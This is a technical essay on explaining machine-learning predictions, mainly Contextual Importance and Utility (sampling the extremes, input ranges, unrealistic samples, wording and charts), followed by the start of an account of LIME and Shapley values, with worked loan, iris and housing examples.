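Främling writes that CIU is guaranteed to be faithful because it needs no surrogate, and that its faithfulness depends only on how accurately one can estimate the extremes. Much of this is right, because every number in a CIU explanation comes from running the model itself. The explanation therefore can't inherit the errors of a simplified copy, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

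Some checks don't require access to the model. All the features of an instance share one present output, so *umin* + CU × (*umax* − *umin*) must be the same for each. In the example with the root and the square, it is 0.178 for both features. The figures that Anjomshoae and colleagues give for a Volkswagen Passat, as scored by a model of car buyers' preferences, fail this test, because the present score comes to about 57 for price, 24 for power, 30 for acceleration and 24 for speed. Presumably they scored each characteristic separately instead of explaining the car's overall score, but the method is faithful by construction only when its definitions are followed.

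*Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* (Främling, Westberg and colleagues, 2021) compares an explanation that lacks fidelity, its word for faithfulness, to a lie. It then gives each method its own "ground truth". For CIU, this is how much the output can change and how favourable the present value is, and fidelity to it depends only on finding the output's extremes. This is correct, but it shows only that CIU measures what it sets out to measure. By the same standard, as the paper acknowledges, Shapley values are also faithful given enough samples. This standard leaves open the harder question of how much of the model's behaviour these numbers capture.

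Varying one feature of an instance produces a curve of model outputs, and CIU uses only the curve's minimum, its maximum and the current output. Suppose an applicant has the lowest possible income and a 20% chance of approval, which would rise steadily to 80% as income rose to its maximum. The model also uses the number of months at the present address. This makes no difference except in a band covering 1% of its range, where a quirk of the training data raises the chance to 80%. If the applicant is outside the band, both features have a CI of 0.6 and a CU of 0. These values correctly tell him that the two features matter equally and that he has the worst possible value for each, but he would probably not guess that 99% of the possible values for months at his address are exactly as bad as his own.

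Averaging over the curve would distinguish the two features. *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations*, a chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook *Explanatory Model Analysis*, defines importance as the average distance between the current output and the outputs for the feature's other values. If every value is weighted equally, this average is 0.3 for income and 0.006 for months at the address.

Using the average also causes problems. For an applicant inside the narrow band, the importance of months at the address would rise from 0.006 to 0.594 even though the curve is the same, while CI would stay at 0.6. The result also depends on the weight given to each value. In the chapter's example of a 47-year-old man on the Titanic, the number of siblings and spouses on board becomes relatively more important if rare values count as much as common ones, because only a few passengers had many relatives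 with them.

CI and CU can also mislead when the function is smooth. Främling and colleagues apply them to the "sombrero" function, *y* = sin(*r*)/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the centre and both features run from −10 to 10. The function has a high hump in the middle and low ripples around it. At *x*₁ = −7.5 and *x*₂ = −1.5 the output is 0.128, on a scale from −0.217 to 1. Changing *x*₁ moves the output between −0.217 and 0.664, which gives a CI of 0.724 and a CU of 0.392, so they call the value of *x*₁ less favourable than average. But the maximum of 0.664 comes from the central hump, which takes up little more than a quarter of the range of *x*₁. Without the hump, CI would be 0.28 and CU almost 1, because −7.5 lies very close to the top of a ripple. The current value is therefore about the best available to anyone who can't change *x*₁ enough to reach the hump.

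The obvious remedy is to show a plot of the output against the feature. Främling points out that people can read CI and CU off such a plot, and *Ceteris-paribus Oscillations* recommends that one always accompany importance scores. The plot would show both the narrow band and the hump, at least to a reader who is comfortable with graphs.

Testing one feature at a time would not help the applicant with a recent default and very high debts, because both of his curves are flat. The explainer would tell him, truthfully, that changing only his default record or only his debts would make no difference, which would leave him without a reason for the refusal. The reason appears only when the explainer tests the two features together, and someone has to think of trying that pair. A model with 20 features has 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets of features.

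## Finding the best and worst reachable outputs

To test one or more features, an explainer needs the lowest and highest outputs the model can produce when only those features change. For a feature such as marital status, she can try every value. Income has too many values for that, so she has to try a sample and hope that the extremes she finds are close to the true ones.

### The sampling algorithm

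Främling has written a Python package, py-ciu, that picks the inputs to try in five steps:

1. List every combination of values of the categorical features under study.
2. List every combination of the lowest and highest values of the numerical features. These are the corners of the search area.
3. Join every categorical combination to every corner.
4. If this gives fewer inputs than the user requested (100 by default), make up the number with random values.
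5. Add the instance itself.

Suppose the explainer varies income and housing together, and an applicant may rent, own or live with family. Combining the three kinds of housing with the lowest and highest incomes gives six inputs. The package adds 94 random inputs and the applicant's own values, runs the model on all 101, and keeps the lowest and highest outputs.

The R version, written by Främling (2019), sets each numerical feature to its lowest and highest value in turn while keeping the others at their present values. According to a comment in the code, this "could/should be generalised" to combinations. The limitation affects groups of features but not single features. For example, if a model's output is the average of two features that run from 0 to 1, and both are 0.5 in the given instance, the Python package finds the true range of 0 to 1 because it tries both features at 0 and both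 at 1. The R code doesn't systematically try these combinations and relies on 95 random inputs to get near them, so it will typically report a CI of about 0.87 instead of 1. For an average of seven features, it would find little more than half of the true range.

### When the extremes are exact

For a single numerical feature, both packages find the exact extremes if the model is monotone, meaning the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases. The extremes then lie at the two ends of the range, which the packages always try.

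The Python package is also exact for groups of features if the output is monotone in each feature whenever the others stay fixed. From any combination of values, moving each feature in turn to whichever end of its range gives the higher output never lowers the output. The result is a corner, where every feature is at an end of its range, so some corner is at least as good as any other combination. The same argument in reverse covers the worst output.

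Learned models are often not monotone. In the earlier example of months at the present address, the chance of approval jumped from 20% to 80% in a band covering 1% of the range. Each random sample has a 99% chance of missing this band, so the chance that 100 samples all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 samples, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. At the default of 100 samples, more than a third of explanations would give the feature a CI of 0, and the rest would give it 0.6.

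Evenly spaced values would be safer for a single feature, since at least one of 101 values always falls inside a band that covers 1% of the range. A plot of the output isn't a reliable check with the default settings, because py-ciu draws its plots from 40 points, and a band this narrow falls between two of them about 60% of the time.

Missing an extreme can make CU too high or too low. If the true range is 20% to 80% and the present output is 40%, CU is 0.33. If the best output in the sample is only 50%, CU rises to 0.67 and the applicant's value looks better than it is. Missing the worst output would lower CU and make the value look worse than it is.

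### What larger groups cost

Testing 20 features one at a time takes about 2,000 runs of the model, and testing all 190 pairs takes about 19,000. Larger groups are harder because a group of *k* numerical features has 2ᵏ corners, which is 128 for seven features, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for 20.

With seven features, the corners exceed the default of 100 samples, so the Python package adds no random inputs, which can make the CU badly wrong. For example, a model might rate a patient's health from seven measurements, such as blood pressure and body temperature, each of which is best in the middle of its range. Every corner then describes someone close to death. The best output in the sample will be the patient's own, and the package will report a CU of 1, the best possible, even if the patient is seriously ill. Requesting more samples helps, but only a user who knows about the problem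 will do so.

Random samples also cover a group of features more thinly than a single feature. A peak that spans a tenth of the range of each of three features covers only a thousandth of their combinations, so 100 random samples miss it about 90% of the time.

Knowledge of the model can greatly reduce the computation the search needs. Främling points out that a linear model needs only two samples per feature, and that one could presumably find the extremes of a tree-based model from its structure. The neural network in his thesis had its extremes at or near known centre points. But an explainer that can only observe inputs and outputs can't use these shortcuts.

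### The input range decides the answer

The algorithm takes the lowest and highest input values as given, and different limits can change an explanation more than any sampling error. For example, a model whose output rises with income might give an applicant who earns 40,000 euros a 35% chance of approval.

| | Incomes of 20,000–200,000 euros | Incomes of 20,000–60,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output | 0.20 | 0.20 |
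| Highest output | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| CI of income | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| CU of income | 0.15/0.70 = 0.21 | 0.15/0.30 = 0.50 |

Both columns correctly describe the same model and applicant. Income matters a great deal and hers is poor when the range is wide, but it matters less than half as much and hers is middling when the range is narrow.

Both packages take the range from the training data unless the user sets it, so one millionaire among past applicants can set the range for everyone. Something similar seems to happen in the census data that Främling uses to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Capital gains account for 30% of the total contextual importance, more than any of the other 11 features. Främling attributes this to how greatly a good value increases the predicted chance of a high income, which is true, but most people in the data have no capital gains.

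The right range depends on the question. The full range suits someone who wants to know how the model treats income in general, while an applicant who wants to know what she could change needs a range limited to incomes within her reach. According to Främling's manual for the R package, the user can set different limits for a particular instance. A lender could also use this option to make an awkward feature look unimportant by narrowing its range, so an explanation should state the range, as in "Between 20,000 and 60,000 euros, your income could move your chance of approval from 20% to 50%."

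### Inputs that could not exist

A range that is reasonable for applicants as a group can include values that are impossible for one of them. If careers in the data last from 0 to 40 years, the sampler will generate a 30-year career for a 19-year-old. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution samples. The training data contained nobody like this, so the model's output may be arbitrary. Even a sensible output would be of little use to her, because she can't have a 30-year career.

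Främling distinguishes three cases:

- **Predictable behaviour.** The outputs for unrealistic inputs stay within the normal limits, as they do for random forests and most other tree-based models. He considers this harmless.
- **Unpredictable behaviour.** The outputs overshoot or undershoot these limits. His sampler is then unsuitable, and he suggests using only samples that are close enough to the training data.
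- **Detectable instability.** A CI or CU outside the range from 0 to 1 reveals that the model has overshot. The explainer could remove the samples responsible or correct the model with artificial training examples.

He leaves the remedies for overshooting to future research, and notes that LIME and the common approximation of Shapley values face similar problems.

Calling predictable behaviour harmless seems too generous. Suppose a random forest gives the 19-year-old, who has worked for one year, a 30% chance of approval. Her chance would be 28% with no career, 34% with three years and 80% with 40 years. All these outputs are within the normal limits. But CIU gives her career a CI of 0.52 and a CU of 0.04, so she learns that it matters a lot and is almost as bad as it could be. If the sampler stopped at three years, the CI would be 0.06 and the CU 0.33.

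The warning sign will also be rare. Many classifiers can only output probabilities between 0 and 1, so CI stays within its bounds however strange the inputs are. CU never goes outside those bounds.

Unrealistic inputs can easily outnumber realistic ones. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) took five numerical features from the same census data and created 5,000 variants of each of 250 people with random noise. About 73% of the variants broke a physical limit, such as a negative capital gain or a working week of more than 168 hours. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. The main reason is probably that most people have no capital gains or losses. Noise turns each of these zeros negative half the time, so about three quarters of the variants have at least one impossible value. CIU's sampler avoids this error because it stays between the lowest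 and highest values in the data, but it can still combine values that never occur together.

In another experiment, Burger changed how LIME samples points around an instance. The explanations changed, but the surrogates' agreement with the model on new inputs did not change to a similar degree. Checking a surrogate's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably reveal whether a different sampler would have given different reasons.

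Another proposal is to correct the outputs instead of the inputs. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) shows that common neural networks give poorly calibrated probabilities for altered inputs, so events given an 80% probability don't happen 80% of the time. Its remedy, ReCalX, adjusts these probabilities before the explanation is computed. This may produce more informative explanations, but a refused applicant wants to know about the model the lender used, which didn't include the adjustment.

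### Free or correlated variation

Any method that works by changing inputs needs a rule for the features it isn't studying. It can vary one feature freely and hold the others fixed, as CIU does, or it can respect correlations, so that a longer career comes with a higher age. Most of the debate concerns Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that the two approaches give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*.

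*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) summarises the main argument for free variation, which is that a feature the model doesn't use gets no credit. Suppose a lender's model uses income and ignores postcodes, but people in some postcodes earn more. Changing only the postcode doesn't change the output, so the postcode's importance is zero. If income changes along with the postcode, the output changes too, and the postcode gets some of the credit. An applicant who read this second explanation might contest the use of their postcode, even though the model ignored it.

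An auditor may want this kind of credit for indirect influence. A model without access to ethnicity can still discriminate through postcodes, and free variation can't reveal this because there is no ethnicity input to change. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, the denial of services to whole neighbourhoods, as the classic case where tracing indirect influence helps.

They also object that free variation makes explanations depend on how the model behaves for inputs that never occur. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which researchers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs used by an explanation method, so the explanations looked fair. Gender discrimination would probably be harder to hide this way when CIU is used, because changing only an applicant's gender usually produces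 another realistic applicant.

Neither approach handles duplicate features well. If a model relies equally on annual and monthly income, changing one of them moves the output only half as far as changing both. Free variation therefore makes each look half as important as a single income feature would in an equivalent model. Correlated variation has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of one feature can change the Shapley values of all the features, even though the predictions stay the same. A CIU explainer can treat the two incomes as a group, which restores their full importance, but the sampler will still combine a high annual income with a low monthly one.

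Correlated variation also requires knowing how the features depend on each other, which the explainer can't learn by querying the black box. She has to fit a second model to the data, and that model's errors will enter the explanation. CIU would then lose its main advantage, which is that every number comes from the black box itself.

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), free variation suits questions about the effect of changing a feature, while correlated variation suits questions about which features carry information about the prediction. This favours free variation for a refused applicant, who needs to know which facts the lender's model used. Recent versions of SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, also vary features freely by default.

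As a compromise, CIU's explainer can change one feature and hold the others fixed, but try only values that occur among otherwise similar people. The unused postcode would still have a CI of 0, and the sampler would no longer give a 19-year-old a 30-year career. But this approach fails for duplicate features. With either monthly or annual income fixed, the other has only one realistic value, so both would get a CI of 0.

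### Recent work on realistic samples

One simple way to find realistic values is to copy them from similar people. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) holds some features fixed, finds the training instances closest to the present one on those features alone, and fills in the remaining features from these neighbours. To study the 19-year-old's career this way, an explainer would find applicants with a similar age, income and debts, and try only their careers. This would be fairly easy in py-ciu, because users can replace its sampler with their own, and its documentation gives more realistic sampling as a reason to do so.

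CIU uses the highest and lowest outputs, so a single wrongly recorded career could set the highest one. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* averages over the neighbours, which limits the effect of one odd neighbour. Including more neighbours can widen the range but never narrow it, so CI would also depend on how many neighbours the explainer chose.

More elaborate tools model the dependence between features. *shapr* (2025) is a package for R and Python that computes Shapley values with several such models. *TabSCM* (2026) generates realistic data from a causal model, which has a separate mechanism for how each variable depends on its causes. In one test it changes attributes such as occupation and working hours and leaves protected attributes alone. Unlike correlations, causal models include the direction of an effect. For example, more education may raise a person's income, but a higher income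 doesn't give her a degree. But a wrong causal model would produce wrong explanations, and the applicant would have no way of noticing.

It is unclear how much this effort would help the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with and without explanations. No version made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made the participants more confident.

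## Turning importance and utility into words and pictures

Most loan applicants would learn nothing from a line such as "income: CI 0.5, CU 0.3". The explainer has to turn it into something like "Your income mattered for this decision, and it counted against you." Software can do this because CI and CU always lie between 0 and 1, so 0.9 is high for any feature of any model.

### From numbers to sentences

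Främling's R package sorts the features by CI, so that the most important one comes first, and then looks up a phrase for each CI and each CU. R Documentation's *ciu.textual* lists the default phrases:

| Value | Phrase for CI | Phrase for CU |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | not important | very bad |
| 0.2–0.4 | slightly important | bad |
| 0.4–0.6 | important | average |
| 0.6–0.8 | very important | good |
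| 0.8–1 | extremely important | very good |

The applicant's income is therefore "important" and "bad". The package describes every feature unless the user sets a maximum, in which case it drops the least important ones.

Främling tries CIU on a neural network that distinguishes three species of iris by the length and width of their petals and sepals (the leaf-like parts beneath the petals). For one flower, the network gives a probability of 83.0% for Virginica, 15.8% for Versicolor and 1.2% for Setosa. With the default phrases, an explanation of the 83.0% would read roughly like this:

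> The flower is a Virginica with a probability of 83%. Petal length is very important (CI = 0.638), and 6 cm is very good (CU = 0.995). Petal width is important (CI = 0.448), and 1.8 cm is good (CU = 0.729). Sepal length is slightly important (CI = 0.309), and 7 cm is very good (CU = 0.990). Sepal width is slightly important (CI = 0.278), and 3.2 cm is very good (CU = 0.880).

The package fills in a fixed template, which is why the text is so stiff. A language model could write something smoother from the same numbers.

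Anjomshoae and colleagues use "typical" for flowers instead of "good", which is an odd word for a petal. The wording matters more with people. A sample output on GitHub describes the value "male" as "very bad" for a passenger on the Titanic, meaning that the model gives a male passenger a lower chance of survival than an otherwise identical female one. A lender explaining a refusal should state that kind of comparison instead of calling a value "bad".

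The phrases for importance also vary. A CI of 0.278 is "slightly important" in the R package but "important" on the four-step scale of Anjomshoae and colleagues, and a CI of 0.27 is "low importance" in Främling's example from the Python package. The four-step scale also ranks "rather important" above "important", though many readers would probably assume the opposite.

Dropping features with a low CI can remove the most useful part of an explanation. In the earlier loan example, the loan's length had a CI of 0.1, so the package would label it "not important" or leave it out. But a different length could raise the applicant's chance of approval from 45% to 50%, which would get her the loan if the lender approves everyone with at least 50%. An explainer should check whether a feature can change the decision before dropping it.

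### A bar with an empty part

Främling also draws CI and CU as a bar chart, which he calls a potential influence plot. Each bar's length shows the feature's CI, and the filled share of the bar shows its CU. The bar for the applicant's income spans half the chart's width and is 30% filled. The filled part represents the 15 percentage points she could lose if her income alone changed, and the empty part represents the 35 points she could gain.

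This makes the chart useful to people who want a better result. Främling's lecture slides give the example of a homeowner who wants to know which renovation would add the most value. The chart also works for someone who is average in every respect, whereas methods that compare a person with the average can give all of that person's features an influence of zero. Främling calls this a "null explanation".

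The empty part of a bar shows how much changing that feature could raise the model's output, even if nobody can make the change. In Främling's Python example, another random forest gives the eight-year-old boy on the Titanic a 61% chance of survival. His age has a CI of 0.67 and a CU of 0.91, so its bar is almost full. The bar for his sex has the largest empty part, 0.27. Främling acknowledges that the plot doesn't show which exact changes to make, whether they are possible or what they would cost.

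The empty parts can't be added up either, because changing one feature may alter the CI and CU of the others. The empty parts of the boy's bars total 0.66 even with his fare left out, but his chance can't rise by more than 0.39.

In another version of the chart, the colour of the bar shows CU, from red through yellow to green. Främling finds that this version shows the potential for change less clearly. It also works poorly for colour-blind readers.

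### Concepts that a user can open

A chart with one bar per feature becomes unreadable when a model has many features. Främling's example is a model that predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa, from 80 features. Many of them also overlap, which hides their joint importance. He therefore names sets of features and treats each set as a single feature. He calls the named sets intermediate concepts, and a collection of them a vocabulary.

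For the iris, Främling uses a vocabulary of two concepts, one for the petals and one for the sepals:

| | CI for Virginica | CU for Virginica | CI for Versicolor | CU for Versicolor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Petal size and shape** | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.895 | 0.189 |
| Petal length | 0.638 | 0.995 | 0.640 | 0.008 |
| Petal width | 0.448 | 0.729 | 0.388 | 0.302 |
| **Sepal size and shape** | 0.399 | 0.910 | 0.320 | 0.104 |
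| Sepal length | 0.309 | 0.990 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| Sepal width | 0.278 | 0.880 | 0.234 | 0.130 |

The explainer first tells the user that the size and shape of the petals are extremely important and very good for Virginica. If she asks why, it gives the importance of each measurement within the pair, calculated earlier as 0.71 for petal length and 0.50 for petal width. The pair has a lower CU than petal length because changing both measurements together could raise the probability from 83% to about 100%, while changing the length alone would add almost nothing.

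The phrases can become confusing at this second level unless the sentence states what the feature is important for. Sepal length covers 0.309/0.399 = 0.77 of the range of its concept, so the package would label it "very important", although it was only "slightly important" for the species.

The vocabulary for the Ames houses includes the garage, basement, lot and condition of the house. A user who asks why the model values a house at $740,222 first sees these concepts, and can then ask what makes the condition important and good. In Umeå University's *Umeå researchers take the lead in developing more understandable AI systems* (2026), Främling recommends starting with condition, size and location instead of a long list of technical parameters.

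Concepts also help when programmers convert a feature such as "neighbourhood" into many yes-or-no inputs, one for each neighbourhood, as they often do. Users don't want a separate explanation of each input, so the explainer groups them again under the original name.

*Do intermediate feature coalitions aid explainability of black-box models?* (Patil and Främling, 2023) organises concepts into levels. At the lowest level each feature stands alone, at the highest all features form one group, and the levels in between divide them into groups that get larger towards the top. A domain expert can supply the part-whole relationships, such as which components belong to a car's engine. The paper illustrates the approach with a car model and the Titanic data. These examples make it plausible that grouping features helps explain a model, but only experiments with users can show whether it does.

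For images, CIU treats regions of neighbouring pixels as features, since a single pixel means nothing to a viewer. The explainer can cover a region, rerun the model and measure how much the output changes. If a region is always either visible or covered, there are only two outputs to compare, so its CU can only be 0 or 1. Främling points out in lecture slides that image explanations mostly show where the model found a bell pepper, not why it is a bell pepper. A region has no name, such as "stalk", until someone gives it one.

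### Why this and not that

If a user asks "Why Virginica and not Versicolor?", the iris table also supports the answer "mainly because of the petal length". Petal length has almost the same CI for both species, but its value is nearly the best possible for Virginica and nearly the worst possible for Versicolor. Changing only the petal length could raise the probability of Versicolor from 16% to 79%, while changing any other single measurement could raise it to 43% at most.

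"Why not Setosa?" has no such answer, because even changing both petal measurements could only raise the probability of Setosa from 1% to 41%. The flower would need different sepals as well.

Comparing outcomes is less useful when there are only two. "Why was I not approved?" gets the same answer as "Why was I refused?", with the utilities reversed. The applicant would learn more from a comparison with someone the lender approved.

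Anjomshoae and colleagues make this kind of comparison with cars. They explain why a model of buyers' preferences favours a Volkswagen Passat over a Volkswagen Vento and a more expensive Citroën XM. The Passat's price has a CI of 0.66 and a CU of 0.67, while its power is almost as important but has a CU of only 0.15. The Vento does better on acceleration and speed, but the Passat's advantage on price outweighs this. The Citroën is better on power, acceleration and speed, and very poor on price. (As noted earlier, these figures seem to come from separate scores for each characteristic, so they illustrate the format better than the method.)

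Anjomshoae and colleagues show the cars' charts next to each other. Främling later argued that two explanations side by side are not a contrastive explanation, because the reader still has to find the differences. He takes the influence formula from the student grades example and replaces the class average with the other option, so a feature's contribution to the contrast is its CI times the difference between the two CUs. By this measure, the basement of the $740,222 house is about 14% better than the basement of a $568,000 house. Främling admits that one might wonder what 14% means for a basement.

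The two houses can also have different CIs for the basement, so the explainer has to choose one. Suppose the basements have CUs of 0.9 and 0.5. The difference between them is 0.14 when multiplied by the first house's CI of 0.35, but only 0.08 with the second house's CI of 0.20. The answers to "Why is A more expensive than B?" and "Why is B cheaper than A?" can therefore differ in how much they attribute to the basement.

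### Explanation as a conversation

One answer rarely tells people everything they want to know. *Social Explainable AI* (Främling, Lim and Rohlfing, 2023) reports on a meeting of researchers who want explanations to develop through conversation, with the user asking questions and showing what she has understood. In the handbook chapter *Generation of Explanatory Content and Requirements for Social XAI*, Främling, Thommes and Wrede (2026) collect questions that users might ask and conclude that CIU can help to answer most of them.

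Främling's lecture slides contain a list of such questions. The first five are within CIU's reach, at least in part, and the last three need other sources:

| Question | What the explainer can use |
|---|---|
| Why? | The features with the highest CI, and their CU |
| Why not? | Features with a high CI and a low CU |
| Why A and not B? | Differences in CU, multiplied by CI |
| What if? | A new run of the model with the changed values |
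| Why is this feature important? | A plot of the output against the feature, or the parts of a concept |
| How confident are you? | Tests of how often the model is right |
| How was the model made? | Documentation of the data and training |
| I disagree. How can I correct this? | Someone with the power to change the decision |

The slides describe the last request as beyond current methods of explanation, though it may well be the most important one for a refused applicant. CIU only partly answers even the question "Why is this feature important?" It can show that the output rises with income, but not why the model learned this from its data. Simple questions of meaning can also require outside information, such as the dataset description that defines "overall quality" in Främling's housing example.

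A method's developers are not ideal judges of which questions matter. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) instead applies and extends the question bank by Liao and colleagues, and examines what experts and lay people need when they use particular systems.

The handbook chapter also requires successive answers to be consistent, whatever their format, vocabulary or level of detail. CIU helps with this because its sentences, bars and contrasts all come from the same two numbers. But random sampling can still make answers inconsistent, since one sample may miss a narrow band of values that another finds. If the explainer drew new samples for every question, a feature could appear unimportant in one answer and very important in the next. The explainer should therefore keep the same samples for the whole conversation.

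Främling, Wrede and Thommes (2026), in *Exploration of Explaining Content*, propose that the system and the user could create new concepts together. For example, an applicant who thinks about what is left at the end of the month might want to group income, rent and existing loan payments. These concepts can only group features the model already uses. If the applicant earned less last year because she was ill, and the model has no feature for illness, a new concept can't add the illness to the explanation.

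### Who chooses the words

The vocabulary is external to the model, so a designer can adapt it to the audience without retraining the model. In his lecture slides, Främling justifies his choice of car one way to his wife and another way to his "techie friends". The disadvantage is that the model provides no check on the words.

A labelling error in the paper by Anjomshoae and colleagues illustrates this. They explain the classification of a flower with the same four measurements as in Främling's example, but they seem to have swapped the names of the petals and sepals. Their generated text reads as fluently as a correct one would, but it concludes that sepal length contributed most, when the number belongs to petal length.

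A designer can also choose a vocabulary that hides things on purpose. The Finnish scoring service could have grouped all four of its features into a concept called "personal profile" and truthfully told the applicant that his profile was very important and bad. He would not have learned that his gender alone made the difference unless the service let him open the concept. The designer can also move a concept up the list by adding features to it, because a larger set never has a lower CI.

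The utility of a concept can also conceal a problem. If a model gives equal weight to income and debts and adds their effects, someone with the best possible income and the worst possible debts gets a CU of 0.5 for "finances". The R package would label this "average", although neither the income nor the debts are average.

"Average" is misleading for single features too, because it refers to the middle of the range of the model's possible outputs, not to other people. If nearly all applicants have a CU of 0.9 for their payment record, an applicant with 0.5 is far below them but is still told that her record is average.

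The designer has similar freedom with the thresholds, which both packages let the user change. Lowering the R package's limits from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 changes the label for a CI of 0.35 from "slightly important" to "very important". A lender could raise the limits to make features it would rather not discuss sound less important.

In his talk at the 2023 meeting, Främling said that people often explain their decisions to convince others that their reasoning was rational. A company has the same motive, and a system that adapts to each user could learn which words lead to the fewest complaints. The handbook *Social explainable AI* (Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on manipulation and deception, including the use of adaptivity for these purposes.

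Some precautions take little effort. The lender can fix its vocabulary and thresholds before it explains any cases, publish them, and let applicants expand every concept to see the individual features in it. It can also replace adjectives with the numbers behind them: "Your chance of approval is now 45%. Changing only your income could move it to anywhere from 30% to 80%."

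## Dividing a prediction among the features: LIME and Shapley values

CIU gives each feature two numbers, which don't have to add up to any particular total. LIME and Shapley values, the best-known methods for explaining single predictions, start from a reference level and give each feature one signed number, its influence. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants an average approval chance of 60% but gives one applicant only 45%. The explanation might start at 60%, subtract 20 points for her income and 5 for the loan's length, and add 10 for her payment record.

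Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this additive feature attribution and define it by a formula:

*g* = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ

Here φ₀ is the reference level, φᵢ is the influence of feature *i*, and *z*ᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. When every feature is present, *g* should equal or approximate the model's output. Lundberg and Lee show that six existing methods, including LIME, fit this formula. The methods differ in how they compute the influences.

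### LIME: a straight line near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME relies on the fact that many curves look almost straight from close up. Even if a linear surrogate can't fit the whole model, one may fit well near a single instance.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe what the standard software does with numerical data such as loan applications:

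1. Divide the values of each feature in the training data into four groups of equal size, for example the lowest quarter of incomes, the next quarter and so on.
2. Create artificial applicants. For each feature, pick one of the four groups at random and then a value within it.
3. Run the model on all of them.
4. Give each artificial applicant a weight, which is larger the more groups they share with the real one.
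5. Fit a weighted linear surrogate to the outputs. Its inputs are yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this income in the same group as hers?"
6. Report the largest coefficients, for example "income between 24,000 and 35,000 euros: −0.12".

In step 5 the software looks for the coefficients that minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the model's outputs and the surrogate's. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues first select a fixed number of features. With 5,000 samples, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

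LIME can expose a bad model quickly. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer needs to see only a few such explanations to distrust the classifier, even if the coefficients are a little off. Such errors matter more to a refused applicant, who gets only one explanation.

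### How LIME's settings change its answer

Someone has to choose the width of the neighbourhood, which determines how quickly the weights fall as artificial applicants become less similar to the real one. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to choose it. The shape of a black-box model is always unknown, and the paper notes that specifying a reasonable width is then difficult, if not impossible.

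The choice of width can reverse an explanation. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) trained a random forest on data about 1,000 German borrowers and explained its predictions using two widths, one half the other. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign, so a fact that counted against a borrower with one width counted in their favour with the other.

Very small widths don't work because they shrink all the coefficients to zero, as Garreau and von Luxburg prove. They recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory. But the default they give is barely local, because an artificial applicant who differs from the real one on every feature still gets about half the weight of one who matches her on all of them. If all the weights were equal, the coefficient for income would be the average output for artificial applicants in her income group minus the average for those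 in the other three groups.

LIME's grouping of feature values can also give similar people opposite explanations. Suppose a model adds 0.3 times some feature to its output, and the feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas, LIME gives every value from 0.25 to 0.5 an influence of −0.05 and every value from 0.5 to 0.75 an influence of +0.05. For two people with values of 0.49 and 0.51, the feature would appear to lower one output and raise the other, although its contributions to the two outputs differ by only 0.006.

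Främling complains that LIME's reference level is unclear. In the version described here, the reference level is the surrogate's output for someone who is in a different group from the applicant on every feature. Few applicants would think to compare themselves with such a person.

LIME can also give different answers when run twice on the same case, because it generates the artificial applicants at random. More samples reduce this variation, though small widths require far more of them. A lender could get the same answer each time by reusing the same random numbers, but the answer would still depend on which numbers were used. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many attempts to repair LIME and points out that the repairs can conflict. For example, making an explanation more local can make it slower to compute.

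The surrogate's output for the applicant may differ from the model's. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear even near the instance. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the result to the user. A lender that uses LIME should at least do this.

### Shapley values: sharing out the difference

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn something together should divide it when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. In an explanation of a prediction, the features are the players, and the amount to divide is the difference between the model's output and the reference level.

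The explainer starts with no features known, so her best guess is the reference level. She then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. The order can matter, so she repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes. The result is the feature's Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

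The sum runs over all sets *S* of features that don't include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

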